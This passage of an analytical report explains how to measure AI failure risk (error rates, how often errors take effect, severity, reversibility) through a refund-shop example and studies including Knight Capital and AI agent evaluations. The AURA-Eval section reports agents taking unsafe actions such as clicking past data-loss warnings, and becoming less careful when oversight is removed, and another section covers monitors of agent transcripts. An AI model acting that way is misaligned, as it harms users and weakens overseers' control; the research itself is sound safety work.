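The accident rate did fall. In 1998 the US Federal Aviation Administration and the industry started a joint programme called Safer Skies, which studied the causes of past crashes and chose measures against the most common ones. Arkansas Online (2007) reported that by 2007 there were so few crashes left to investigate that safety experts had turned to data from safe flights. The 57th edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* records a 60% fall in the worldwide fatal accident rate over two decades, while departures rose by more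 than 20%. Together, these figures imply that the number of fatal accidents fell by about half.

The weekly-crash projection showed what would happen if nobody made flying safer, so the later fall in the rate doesn't refute it. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the commission's goal or from Safer Skies, because newer aircraft and better equipment were also replacing older ones.

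A recent case from software has a steadier failure rate, although the failures are harder to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before they are added to the product. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times.

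AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

To check quality, they looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, but they estimate that reverts per developer still grew 1.4 times because pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times.

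A revert doesn't always mean that a change caused harm, because a developer may undo a change before any customer has used it, or because a launch has moved to another date. A serious fault may also do damage for weeks without leading to a revert, if nobody notices it or someone fixes it with new code. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that has become hard to maintain, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. They also found that the number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, but could not tell whether these fixed old bugs or bugs in the new AI-written code.

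Human review also did not keep up with the growing volume. The number of developers who reviewed code grew only 1.5 times, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the AI reviewers missed problems that people would have caught, the revert rate could have stayed flat while more faults reached customers. The revert rate is therefore weaker evidence of quality at the end of the study than at the start.

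Counting pull requests understates how much more code the company was changing, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The researchers estimate that lines changed per developer grew by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.8 for pull requests. If faults rise in proportion to lines changed, exposure grew faster than the company's own metric.

### Counting the actions of AI agents

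Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies how customers used Claude, the company's AI model, as an agent in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. They also studied sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because they could follow these from beginning to end.

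Claude rated each tool call in the sample from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale ran from following explicit human instructions to operating independently. When similar calls were grouped, those retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while those trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy.

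Most actions had low risk scores, and nearly half were in software engineering. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

The sample of roughly a million calls still included about 8,000 irreversible actions. If 1% of them were wrong, there would be 80 irreversible errors.

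The share also looks small because the denominator includes every tool call, and many calls only read a file or run a search. If one call in ten changed anything outside the system, and all the irreversible calls were among these, 8% of the consequential actions would be irreversible. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem in that sampling individual calls gives more weight to jobs with many steps. If an agent edits 200 files and then emails a customer in each job, every job includes an irreversible action, but only about 0.5% of the agent's calls are irreversible.

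The estimated share of calls with a human involved is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. They therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer may have people who review the results later, which Anthropic can't observe. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

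People also changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users missed, and users may interrupt only after an action has taken effect.

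The 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Duration is only a rough guide to exposure, because a faster model can take more actions in less time.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted actions directly in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about 5 actions per instruction in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. If each action had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error per instruction would be 4.9%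 for novices and 11.4% for experts. However, experts' sessions succeeded more often, so their error rate per action may well have been lower. The counts also include some actions that only read files.

The ratings in both studies come from a model, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting most of the underlying data. Anthropic advises using the risk and autonomy scores as comparisons between actions rather than as absolute measurements. Some of the actions may not have been real. The researchers could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and they believe many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

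Small classification errors matter most for rare categories. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reversible actions as irreversible, more than half of the actions it labelled irreversible would be false alarms. If it instead missed half of the irreversible actions and raised no false alarms, the true share of irreversible actions would be 1.6%. A shop with its own agent can avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the tools that send money or messages and counting every call to them in its logs.

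## The chance that an error takes effect

Each month, the clerk catches 180 of the adviser's 200 wrong suggestions and approves the other 20, so the take-effect probability, q, is 10%. If a temporary replacement approves everything, q rises to 100% and 200 wrong refunds go out. The adviser is still the same model with a 2% error rate, so no test of the model would reveal the difference.

Safeguards other than a reviewer can also stop errors. A system without permission to make gift-card payments can't send a wrong gift card. Other software may enforce a limit. If the payment server rejects any refund larger than the original purchase, and 60 of the 200 errors break this rule, the server stops all 60. If the clerk misses 10% of the remaining 140, q falls to 7%. A delay lowers q only if someone or something checks the payments before they go out. For example, a program can compare payments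 held overnight with the day's orders and cancel the mismatches.

Srivastava requires that limits on a system work outside the model's judgment. An instruction telling the adviser never to refund more than $100 fails this test, because the model that makes the error would also have to apply the rule. In one of his invented examples, an agent fails in 4% of sessions and 80% of the failures cause harm. Adding a limit check on a separate server cuts that share to 1%. The expected loss per session falls from 1.92 to 0.028 currency units, although the agent fails just as often. Average severity rises from 60 to 70 because the harms that remain are the larger ones, so a shop that adds a safeguard should measure severity again.

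### Srivastava and Sah's proof

Srivastava and Sah built their formula around this factor. For each decision,

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H],

where *F* is a failure, *H* is harm, *S* is severity and *A* is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. They set *A* to the highest of three scores, which measure how much the system decides by itself, how hard it is for a person to override and how slowly failures come to light.

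The proof first separates decisions that end in harm from those that don't. Harmless decisions cost nothing, so the expected loss is P(H) × E[S | H]. The chance of harm then splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H | F, A) × P(F) + P(H | no F, A) × P(no F).

If harm requires a failure, the second part is zero, and substituting the first part for P(H) gives the formula.

The shop's 30-day rule breaks this assumption, because 50 customers a month lose money through correct refusals.

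The proof also assumes that the failure probability doesn't depend on automation. This is harmless for one fixed system, because P(F) can be that system's failure rate. It matters when someone predicts the effect of more automation by changing only q. Suppose the clerk used to tidy garbled requests before the adviser read them. Without the clerk, q rises from 10% to 100%, but p may also rise from 2% to 3%, which would mean 300 wrong refunds a month instead of the predicted 200. Srivastava and Sah note that the prediction could also be too high, if companies test their most automated systems more thoroughly.

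A second theorem equates P(H | F, A) with the chance that the system carries out a failed output. This is useful because a company can find executed actions in its logs, while harm may take months to appear. The theorem holds only if every executed failure causes harm. If 5 of the 20 wrong refunds are off by a cent, only 15 do real damage, and the chance of harm given an error is 7.5%, not 10%. The working formula avoids this problem by averaging severity over all 20 refunds, including the 5 that do no real damage. The total loss is $4,000, which averages $200 over all 20 refunds or $266.67 over the 15 harmful ones. Multiplying 20 by $266.67 would overstate the total as $5,333.

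The theorem also assumes that harm requires execution, so it excludes harm from failures to act. If the adviser overlooks a request and the customer never gets a refund, the logs contain no executed error to count.

### The credit example

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with an invented lender that receives 1,000 applications a month. Its AI system fails on 3% of them, and each harm costs $50,000.

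| | High automation | Low automation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per month | 30 | 30 |
| Share that takes effect | 85% | 15% |
| Expected harms | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected monthly loss | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

Human review reduces the expected loss by $1,050,000, or 82%. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender still gains $950,000.

The 82% comes entirely from the two assumed values of q, since 1 − 0.15/0.85 is 0.82 whatever the failure rate or severity. The 15% is also optimistic, because it requires reviewers to catch 85% of all failures. In the low-automation case, they review only approvals above $10,000, so wrongly rejected applicants would get no review. If 70% of the failures were among the approvals they review and they caught 85% of those failures, q would be 40.5% and the expected loss $607,500.

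In Srivastava and Sah's formula, a higher q makes improving the model more valuable but doesn't change the value of reducing q. Cutting q by one percentage point saves the lender $15,000 a month whether q starts at 85% or 15%. Cutting the failure rate by one point saves $425,000 a month when q is 85%, but only $75,000 when q is 15%. Srivastava and Sah nevertheless conclude that when q is high, a company gains more from reducing q and should shift its budget from improving the model to adding safeguards. Safeguards may still be the better purchase if the first few are cheap and effective, but the lender would have to find out what they cost.

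### Knight Capital

In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital had few safeguards to stop an error from reaching the market, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

The error arose in Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In late July a technician failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that detected when an order was complete, without retesting the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch turned that function on, and the server kept sending orders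 after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

The next day, Knight Capital Group (2012) put the loss at about $440 million. The SEC gives a figure of more than $460 million, consistent with the $461.1 million, including related costs, that the firm later reported (Finextra, *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*).

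Knight missed several chances to stop the error. It didn't require a second technician to check the installation, which the SEC thinks could have prevented the incident. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block any orders. Most of Knight's controls against erroneous orders acted before orders reached the router, where this error began. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which set off the old function on those too.

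Whether a safeguard lowers q or severity depends on what the firm counts as an action. If it counts software installations, a second technician lowers q, while an automatic $2 million cutoff lowers severity because it acts only after the error has taken effect. If it counts individual orders, the same cutoff lowers q by blocking most of them. Either unit works if the firm uses it throughout.

None of this supports Srivastava and Sah's inference that the installation had a 98% chance of failing. As the first section explained, they treat one realised loss as an average. They also use their automation score of 0.9 as the chance of harm given failure, although their credit example pairs the same score with 0.85. They use the estimated maximum exposure, $500 million, as the average severity. With the SEC's loss figure of $460 million, the same calculation gives a failure probability of 102%.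 Knight's loss is evidence of how severe one failure was, but estimating how often installations failed would require counting both the failures and the total number of installations.

Srivastava and Sah also estimate that a kill switch acting within five minutes and human approval of unusual orders would together have cut q to 0.15 and the expected loss to $74 million. The kill switch would mainly have limited severity. If the losses built up evenly, five minutes of trading would still have cost about $51 million.

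### How hard a reviewer looks

A clerk's miss rate can change, because people check less when they expect fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer whose chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. Longer checks catch more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the last.

Suppose a missed error adds *c* minutes of work later and a detected one takes *R* minutes to fix. A reviewer who knows the error rate and wants to minimise total time will check until the share of drafts that go out with an error falls to κ/(*c* − *R*). With κ = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, that share is 0.85%. It doesn't depend on the model's error rate, as long as that rate is above 0.85%.

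Dividing 0.85% by the error rate gives q. If the model errs on 10% of drafts, q is 8.5%. If a better model errs on 2%, q rises to 42%, because the reviewer spends less time on each draft. The better model saves time, but the reviewer misses just as many errors. This result depends on the assumed detection curve. With other curves, the number of missed errors rises or falls as the model changes.

Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on AI-written briefs containing figures from company filings. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate instead of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. The share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. The test used one model with explicit costs in its prompt, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

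In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With a standard display of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. A clerk's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring q.

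### Measuring a safeguard

The shop can measure q by planting wrong suggestions among the real ones and counting how many the clerk approves, as long as it blocks the planted payments afterwards. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the inspectors already know. In *Human review*, the UK data protection regulator (ICO) suggests a similar exercise that it calls mystery shopping.

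The workload has to be realistic. A clerk who gets 100 requests in a quiet room, half of them wrong, will soon start looking for mistakes. If the shop instead plants 50 errors among a month's 10,000 requests, the error rate the clerk sees rises only from 2% to 2.5%. Srivastava also asks evaluators to count how often reviewers reject correct outputs. A clerk who rejects everything has a q of zero, but also rejects all 9,800 correct suggestions. If the reviewer cannot block an action, Srivastava gives the review no credit.

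The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through 11 configurations of AI reviewing systems. The models found his first set of errors too easily, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting important information. The best system then caught 71. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. If the shop plants only wrong amounts, it won't learn how often the clerk overlooks a missing date check.

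Testers can check a limit enforced by software without waiting for the model to make a mistake. In Srivastava's invented example of a refund agent, they send forbidden refunds straight to the payment system. None of 60 attempts succeeds, so the upper bound on the rate at which such refunds get through is about 6%. He also recommends running the same test with the safeguard switched off. In a hypothetical example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The observed rates are 30% and 1.25%, so the safeguard seems to let through about 4% of the harm. But dividing the upper bound of the second rate by the lower bound of the first gives 41%, so a test this small establishes much less than the observed rates suggest.

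Errors that never reach a reviewer also count toward q. If the clerk sees only half of the wrong suggestions and catches 90% of those, q is 55%. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws across all the activity of AI agents at the companies that develop them, including the parts that no person normally sees. They estimate from Anthropic's reports that the company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of those. Apollo Research, where they work, has tested such monitors with planted failures, but they know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They also warn that tests with planted flaws probably overstate how often reviewers catch real ones, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

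A detected error can still take effect if nobody stops it in time. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Srivastava calculates the chance that a safeguard stops a failure by multiplying the chance that the failure is detected, the chance that someone then intervenes in time, and the chance that the intervention works. If these are 90%, 80% and 80%, the safeguard stops 57.6% of failures and q is 42.4%, assuming that every other failure takes effect. Measuring only detection would put q at 10%.

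### Two safeguards together

Suppose the clerk misses 10% of errors and a software check misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives 2%, but this is the chance that both miss an error only if their misses are independent. Without that assumption, all the shop knows is that

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(*a*, *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the two miss rates. Here the chance could be anything from 0 to 10%. Out of 200 errors, the clerk misses 20 and the software misses 40, so the result depends on how far these two groups overlap.

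| Overlap | Errors that both miss | q | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| As expected if independent | 4 | 2% | $160 |
| Software misses everything the clerk misses | 20 | 10% | $800 |

The losses assume that severity and the recovered share stay the same. In the last row, the software check has added nothing.

Some overlap is likely, because an error that is hard for one checker to see is often hard for another. If the clerk and the software rely on the same wrong purchase date, both will approve the refund. Litvak's results show partial overlap in what AI reviewers miss. Together, his 11 systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. If their misses had been independent, almost no errors would be expected to escape all 11, but seven did. The systems also produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were correct.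 A clerk who had to read that many warnings might start ignoring them.

The upper limit of 10% holds only if both miss rates stay the same when the safeguards work together. If the clerk starts to trust the software and misses 60% of errors instead of 10%, the chance that both miss is 12% if the misses are independent and could be as high as 20%. Either would be worse than the clerk's 10% without the software. The shop should therefore plant errors before the first safeguard, with both in normal use, and count how many get past both.

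## Severity: how much damage one failure does

The working formula uses an average severity of $200 for each wrong refund that gets past the clerk, but a single one can cost much more or less. The damage from a failure depends on four things: how harmful the act is in itself, how widely its effects spread, how vulnerable those affected are, and how long it takes someone to stop it.

If the system refunds $300 for a $30 kettle, that one refund costs the shop $270. A wrong entry in the price list that adds $10 to every kettle refund does less damage each time, but it would cost $5,000 if all 500 buyers returned their kettles. The blast radius is 500 accounts even if only 60 buyers ask for a refund. The shop can work out the blast radius in advance from what the system has permission to change, but it learns the actual damage only after a failure.

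The damage can also spread beyond what an action directly touches. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents described below, distinguishes the number of people, files or services an action touches from the number of other systems that depend on them. If an agent corrupts a price list that the website, the warehouse and the accounts all use, it changes only one file but disrupts three systems.

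Vulnerability is harder to see in the shop's records. A wrongly refused $40 refund may be a nuisance to one customer and leave another unable to pay a bill, but the records show $40 in both cases.

### Errors that repeat until someone stops them

When a system repeats the same error, the damage depends on how fast it works:

**damage = actions per minute × minutes until stopped × damage per action.**

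Suppose the refund system now pays customers itself, and a botched update makes it overpay each customer by $25. It is working through a backlog at 6 refunds a minute, so it loses $150 a minute. Staff stop it after 40 minutes, when the damage is 40 × $150, or $6,000. By comparison, Knight Capital lost almost $10 million a minute.

Suppose that, of the 40 minutes, staff took 30 to notice the problem, 8 to find someone with the authority to act and 2 to shut the system down. An instant off switch would have saved only $300, while an alert that let staff notice the problem in 5 minutes would have saved $3,750.

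The formula assumes a steady rate and equal damage from each action. It applies only while the system has something left to act on. If the backlog held 150 requests, the system would have finished them after 25 minutes, and the damage would have stopped at $3,750 even if nobody had noticed the failure.

The shop can count the botched update as one error with a severity of $6,000 or as 240 errors with a severity of $25, but it must not multiply 240 by $6,000.

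### How AI agents respond to higher stakes

A careful employee checks a message to the whole company more thoroughly than a note to one colleague. If AI agents did the same, their most damaging errors would be rarer than their average error rate suggests. To test whether agents adjust in this way, Shang and colleagues changed one feature of a situation at a time. Four of the six features they used belong to severity in the working formula.

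| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk | Factor in the working formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | a message with a scheduling error | a message with leaked passwords | severity |
| Scale | one recipient | all employees | severity |
| Target susceptibility | operational logs | health records | severity |
| System dependency | a personal draft | a company-wide email template | severity |
| Oversight | a mandatory confirmation prompt | no review before the action | take-effect probability |
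| Reversibility | a file in the recycle bin | a secret made public | recovered share |

The researchers started from 157 records of agents at work in which any risk came from the task itself, not from an attacker. They cut each record off just before a risky decision and asked the model under test for the next thought and action. To create a variation, an AI model rewrote what the user or the software had said but left the agent's earlier steps unchanged. Three AI reviewers then checked that only the intended feature had changed, and a majority approved 650 of 916 variations. Human checks during development had found that features sometimes changed together, which is hard to prevent entirely in written scenarios.

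The finished test has 1,249 items. In about half of them, the agent can carry out the request safely. In the others, doing what the user asked would cause the harm, so the agent should refuse, ask for confirmation or suggest something else.

Shang and colleagues tested 20 models. Five were frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1), ten were other models with publicly available weights from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and GPT-OSS families, and five were trained specifically for safety. The frontier models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way to do the task existed, and in 27% to 40% when none did. The ten other general models acted unsafely in 58% to 83% of cases when no safe way existed.

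The agents adjusted only partly to higher stakes. In one record, a user asked for a computer to shut down at midnight while a video editor was still running. The agent clicked through the data-loss warning, but it waited when the running program was a database migration with 47 of 312 tables finished.

Across a subset of models, counting only items with no safe way to comply, the average share of unsafe actions was 38% after the harm became more intense, 41% after the target became more vulnerable, 57% after the action reached more people or files, and 60% after oversight disappeared. Not every feature can vary in every record, so these averages come from different sets of scenarios, which may explain part of the gap.

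A better comparison uses the same scenario before and after the change. Models that had acted safely at first switched to an unsafe action in 14 of 78 cases (18%) when the scale increased, and in 45 of 86 (52%) when oversight disappeared. Both changes should have made the models more careful. Without oversight, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 2 of 10 cases and Qwen3 32B in 8 of 9.

The sample is small. Nine models produced the 86 cases, and none contributed more than 13, so many of the cases are probably the same few scenarios given to different models. The count includes only changes for the worse, and some of these would occur by chance if a model's answers vary from run to run.

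The oversight changes may also have altered other parts of the scenarios. In one scenario, an agent has to share a customer list with a marketing agency. In the original version, the user asks it to check for sensitive data first, and most models stopped when they found names and phone numbers. In the variation, the user says they will be unavailable, approves the sharing in advance and calls the data "standard marketing contact info". All nine models shared the list. An agent might reasonably give weight to the user's approval, so this isn't a clean test of how it behaves when nobody is watching.

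AI judges decided which actions were unsafe. A panel of such judges agreed with human labels 79% of the time in a check of 84 actions, which is good enough to support the large differences between models but not differences of a few points. The test covers only the agent's next action, so it doesn't measure how much damage a longer run would do. The results still give the shop a reason not to assume that an agent will be more careful with a refund to 500 customers than with a refund to one.

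### Money, records and injuries

So far the shop's losses have been in dollars. If the refund system also emails customers' addresses to strangers, the shop has to decide how to add exposed records to lost money. Combining different kinds of harm is even harder for systems that can injure people.

Some harms are hard even to count. The AI Harm Framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harms, which people can observe and verify, from intangible ones, which have no material effect or can't be observed directly. A broken machine is a tangible harm, while a loss of privacy may not be. Users can add categories to the framework, but it does not yet cover the severity or spread of harm, which are left to future versions.

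The main argument for putting everything on one scale is that people already make these trade-offs whenever they spend money on safety. Suppose the shop pays $2,000 a month for a check that protects 400 customer records, or $5 per record, but turns down one that would protect 1,000 different records for $1,000 a month, or $1 per record. Switching to the second check would protect 600 more records and save $1,000 a month. Unless the first 400 records are much more sensitive, the shop is spending its money badly, and it would have noticed had it put a price on a record.

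Nagaraj and Lee disagree. They see no common unit for such harms and argue that a fixed exchange rate hides a value judgement. The shop's past spending doesn't settle the matter either, because the shop may have bought the first check only to satisfy a regulator. The shop would also be choosing a price for a harm that falls mostly on its customers.

If one version of the refund system loses $800 a month and exposes 20 records, while another loses $500 and exposes 100, the dollar value assigned to each exposed record can decide which version looks safer.

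| Price per exposed record | First version | Second version | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $820 | $600 | second |
| $10 | $1,000 | $1,500 | first |

The totals are equal if each exposed record counts as a $3.75 loss. The shop can therefore keep the two harms separate and ask only whether exposing a record is worse than losing $3.75. That is much easier to answer than what a record is worth, and anyone who disagrees with the shop's conclusion can see exactly where they differ.

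A scale that covers every kind of harm can also accidentally change how it weighs one kind against another from level to level. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a workbook for rating the risks of AI systems. Its six severity levels each have a minimum number of deaths and an equivalent amount of damage in dollars. Dividing the dollars by the deaths gives the implied price of a death at each level.

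| Level | Deaths | Damage | Implied damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |

The figure at level 4 looks like a mistake for $400 billion, and the one at level 6 may reflect the world's total wealth. A loss of $100 billion counts as level 4, but at the usual $10 million per death it equals 10,000 deaths, which is only level 3. An assessor who didn't do the division would miss this inconsistency.

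Nagaraj and Lee prefer a separate limit for each kind of harm. In their financial example, the treasury sets the limit on monetary losses, the head of information security the limit on exposed data, and the compliance department the limit on breaches. Only a committee responsible for the whole firm may trade one limit against another, and some limits cannot be traded. With limits of $1,000 and 50 records, the shop would accept the first version of its system and reject the second.

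Setting separate limits also involves a value judgement, since someone has to choose 50 records rather than 150. With a limit of 150, both versions would pass and the shop would still have to choose between them. But the limits make it clear who made the judgement, and a firm can enforce them without agreeing on a price for every kind of harm.

### Why scores from 1 to 5 should not be multiplied

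Many organisations avoid units by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5. They place each risk on a grid called a risk matrix, and often multiply the two scores to rank the risks. Suppose the shop uses these bands.

| Score | Chance in a month | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | under $100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $100 to $1,000 |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
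| 5 | over 50% | over $100,000 |

Each month, the system has a 60% chance of sending out some duplicate vouchers, which costs $150 and scores 5 × 2 = 10. It has a 9% chance of paying a whole batch of refunds twice, which costs $9,000 and scores 3 × 3 = 9. The shop would deal with the vouchers first, although the expected loss is $90 a month from the vouchers and $810 from the double payments.

The ranking goes wrong because the scores are ordinal, meaning they show only order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The shop could label its severity bands 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without changing their order. The vouchers would still score 10, but the double payments would score 12 and move to the top of the list, so the ranking depends on arbitrary labels and can't guide spending.

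Adding the scores works better if every band is ten times as high as the one below it. Each score is then a rough logarithm, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. If the shop merged its top two likelihood bands into one from 10% to 100%, both failures would score 6, which still hides the ninefold difference between $90 and $810.

Any coarse grid can give very different risks the same score. A 1.1% chance of losing $1,100 and a 9% chance of losing $9,000 both score 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, although the expected losses are about $12 and $810.

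The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described these faults in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a matrix can rate the smaller risk higher, and that it can do worse than random choice when frequent failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The vouchers and the double payments follow that pattern, as do many failures in practice.

People who use matrices can reasonably defend them by pointing out that nobody knows the exact numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because precise probabilities for unprecedented events would give a false impression of accuracy. Their workbook uses a table to assign each combination of severity and likelihood a risk level from 0 to 9, rather than multiplying scores. Assessors must record the evidence and assumptions behind each score, and the summary keeps the highest risk level in each group so that milder scenarios don't lower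 it.

A lookup table solves the problem of arbitrary labels but not the problem of wide bands. In Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook, one square covers events that would kill between 700 and 40,000 people and have a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Expected deaths range from 0.7 to 400 in that square, and from 0.07 to 40 in the square for the next lower likelihood. If the table gives the first square a higher risk level, some scenarios with 1 expected death will rank above others with 30.

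If the shop is unsure of the numbers, it can use ranges and still keep the units. A 1% to 10% chance each month of losing $1,000 to $10,000 gives an expected loss of $10 to $1,000 a month. This range reflects the shop's uncertainty, and unlike a score of 9, it can be compared with the price of a fix.

### When rare losses dominate the average

Even with accurate figures in dollars, average severity can mislead. Suppose the shop's losses over 20 months were as follows.

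| Loss in the month | Number of months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 8 | $800 |
| $200 | 6 | $1,200 |
| $500 | 4 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | 1 | $2,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

The mean is $16,000 ÷ 20, or $800 a month, but the loss was below $800 in 18 of the 20 months. One month accounts for most of the total, and without it the mean would be $316. If each month has a 5% chance of being that bad, a shop that keeps records for one year has a 54% chance of never seeing such a month. Most shops with one year of records would therefore underestimate their expected loss, and a few would greatly overestimate it.

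Banks and insurers describe the tail, the rare and very large losses, with two other measures. Value at risk at the 90% level is the smallest amount that at least 90% of losses do not exceed. Here, 18 of the 20 monthly losses were $500 or less, so value at risk is $500. Expected shortfall at the 90% level is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. The two worst months cost $2,000 and $10,000, so expected shortfall is $6,000.

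Value at risk does not measure how bad the worst months are. If the largest loss had been $100,000 instead of $10,000, value at risk would still be $500, while expected shortfall would rise to $51,000 and the mean to $5,300.

Value at risk can also understate the danger when a manager calculates it separately for each system. Suppose the shop runs two systems, each with an independent 4% chance of losing $10,000 in a month. At the 95% level, each has a value at risk of zero, because it loses nothing in 96% of months. But the chance that at least one of them fails is 7.8%, so together they have a value at risk of $10,000, even though their separate values add up to zero.

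Expected shortfall doesn't have this fault. It is $8,000 for each system and $10,320 for the two together, which is less than the sum, as it should be when the systems are unlikely to fail in the same month. This is why Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall for their limits. In one of their invented examples, an agent loses more than 210 times its expected loss in one episode out of 1,000.

Expected shortfall is hard to estimate because it depends on the cases with the least data. The shop's figure of $6,000 comes from two months, and a third bad month could easily change it by thousands of dollars. The shop also cannot calculate it from the working formula, which keeps only the average severity. It needs the full list of losses, as well as estimates of how large the losses could be from failures that have not happened yet.

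## Reversibility: whether the damage can be undone

Reversibility is the degree to which a given party can undo the damage within a given time and at a given cost, so calling refunds "reversible" is vague without specifying all three. The shop recovers 80% of the damage from wrong refunds, so $4,000 of damage a month leaves a loss of $800. Its chance of recovering any particular refund depends on who tries, how soon and at what cost. On the same day, the payment company can cancel the transfer for free. A week later, the shop has to ask the customer to return the money. If the customer refuses, a court could order repayment, but the case would cost far more than $200.

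Restoring something to its earlier state doesn't always repair the damage. Shang and colleagues define reversibility by how far the affected entity can be restored, which is very little after a leak. If the refund system publishes the shop's customer list, the shop still has the list and can take the public copy down within minutes, but it can't make anyone who read the list forget it.

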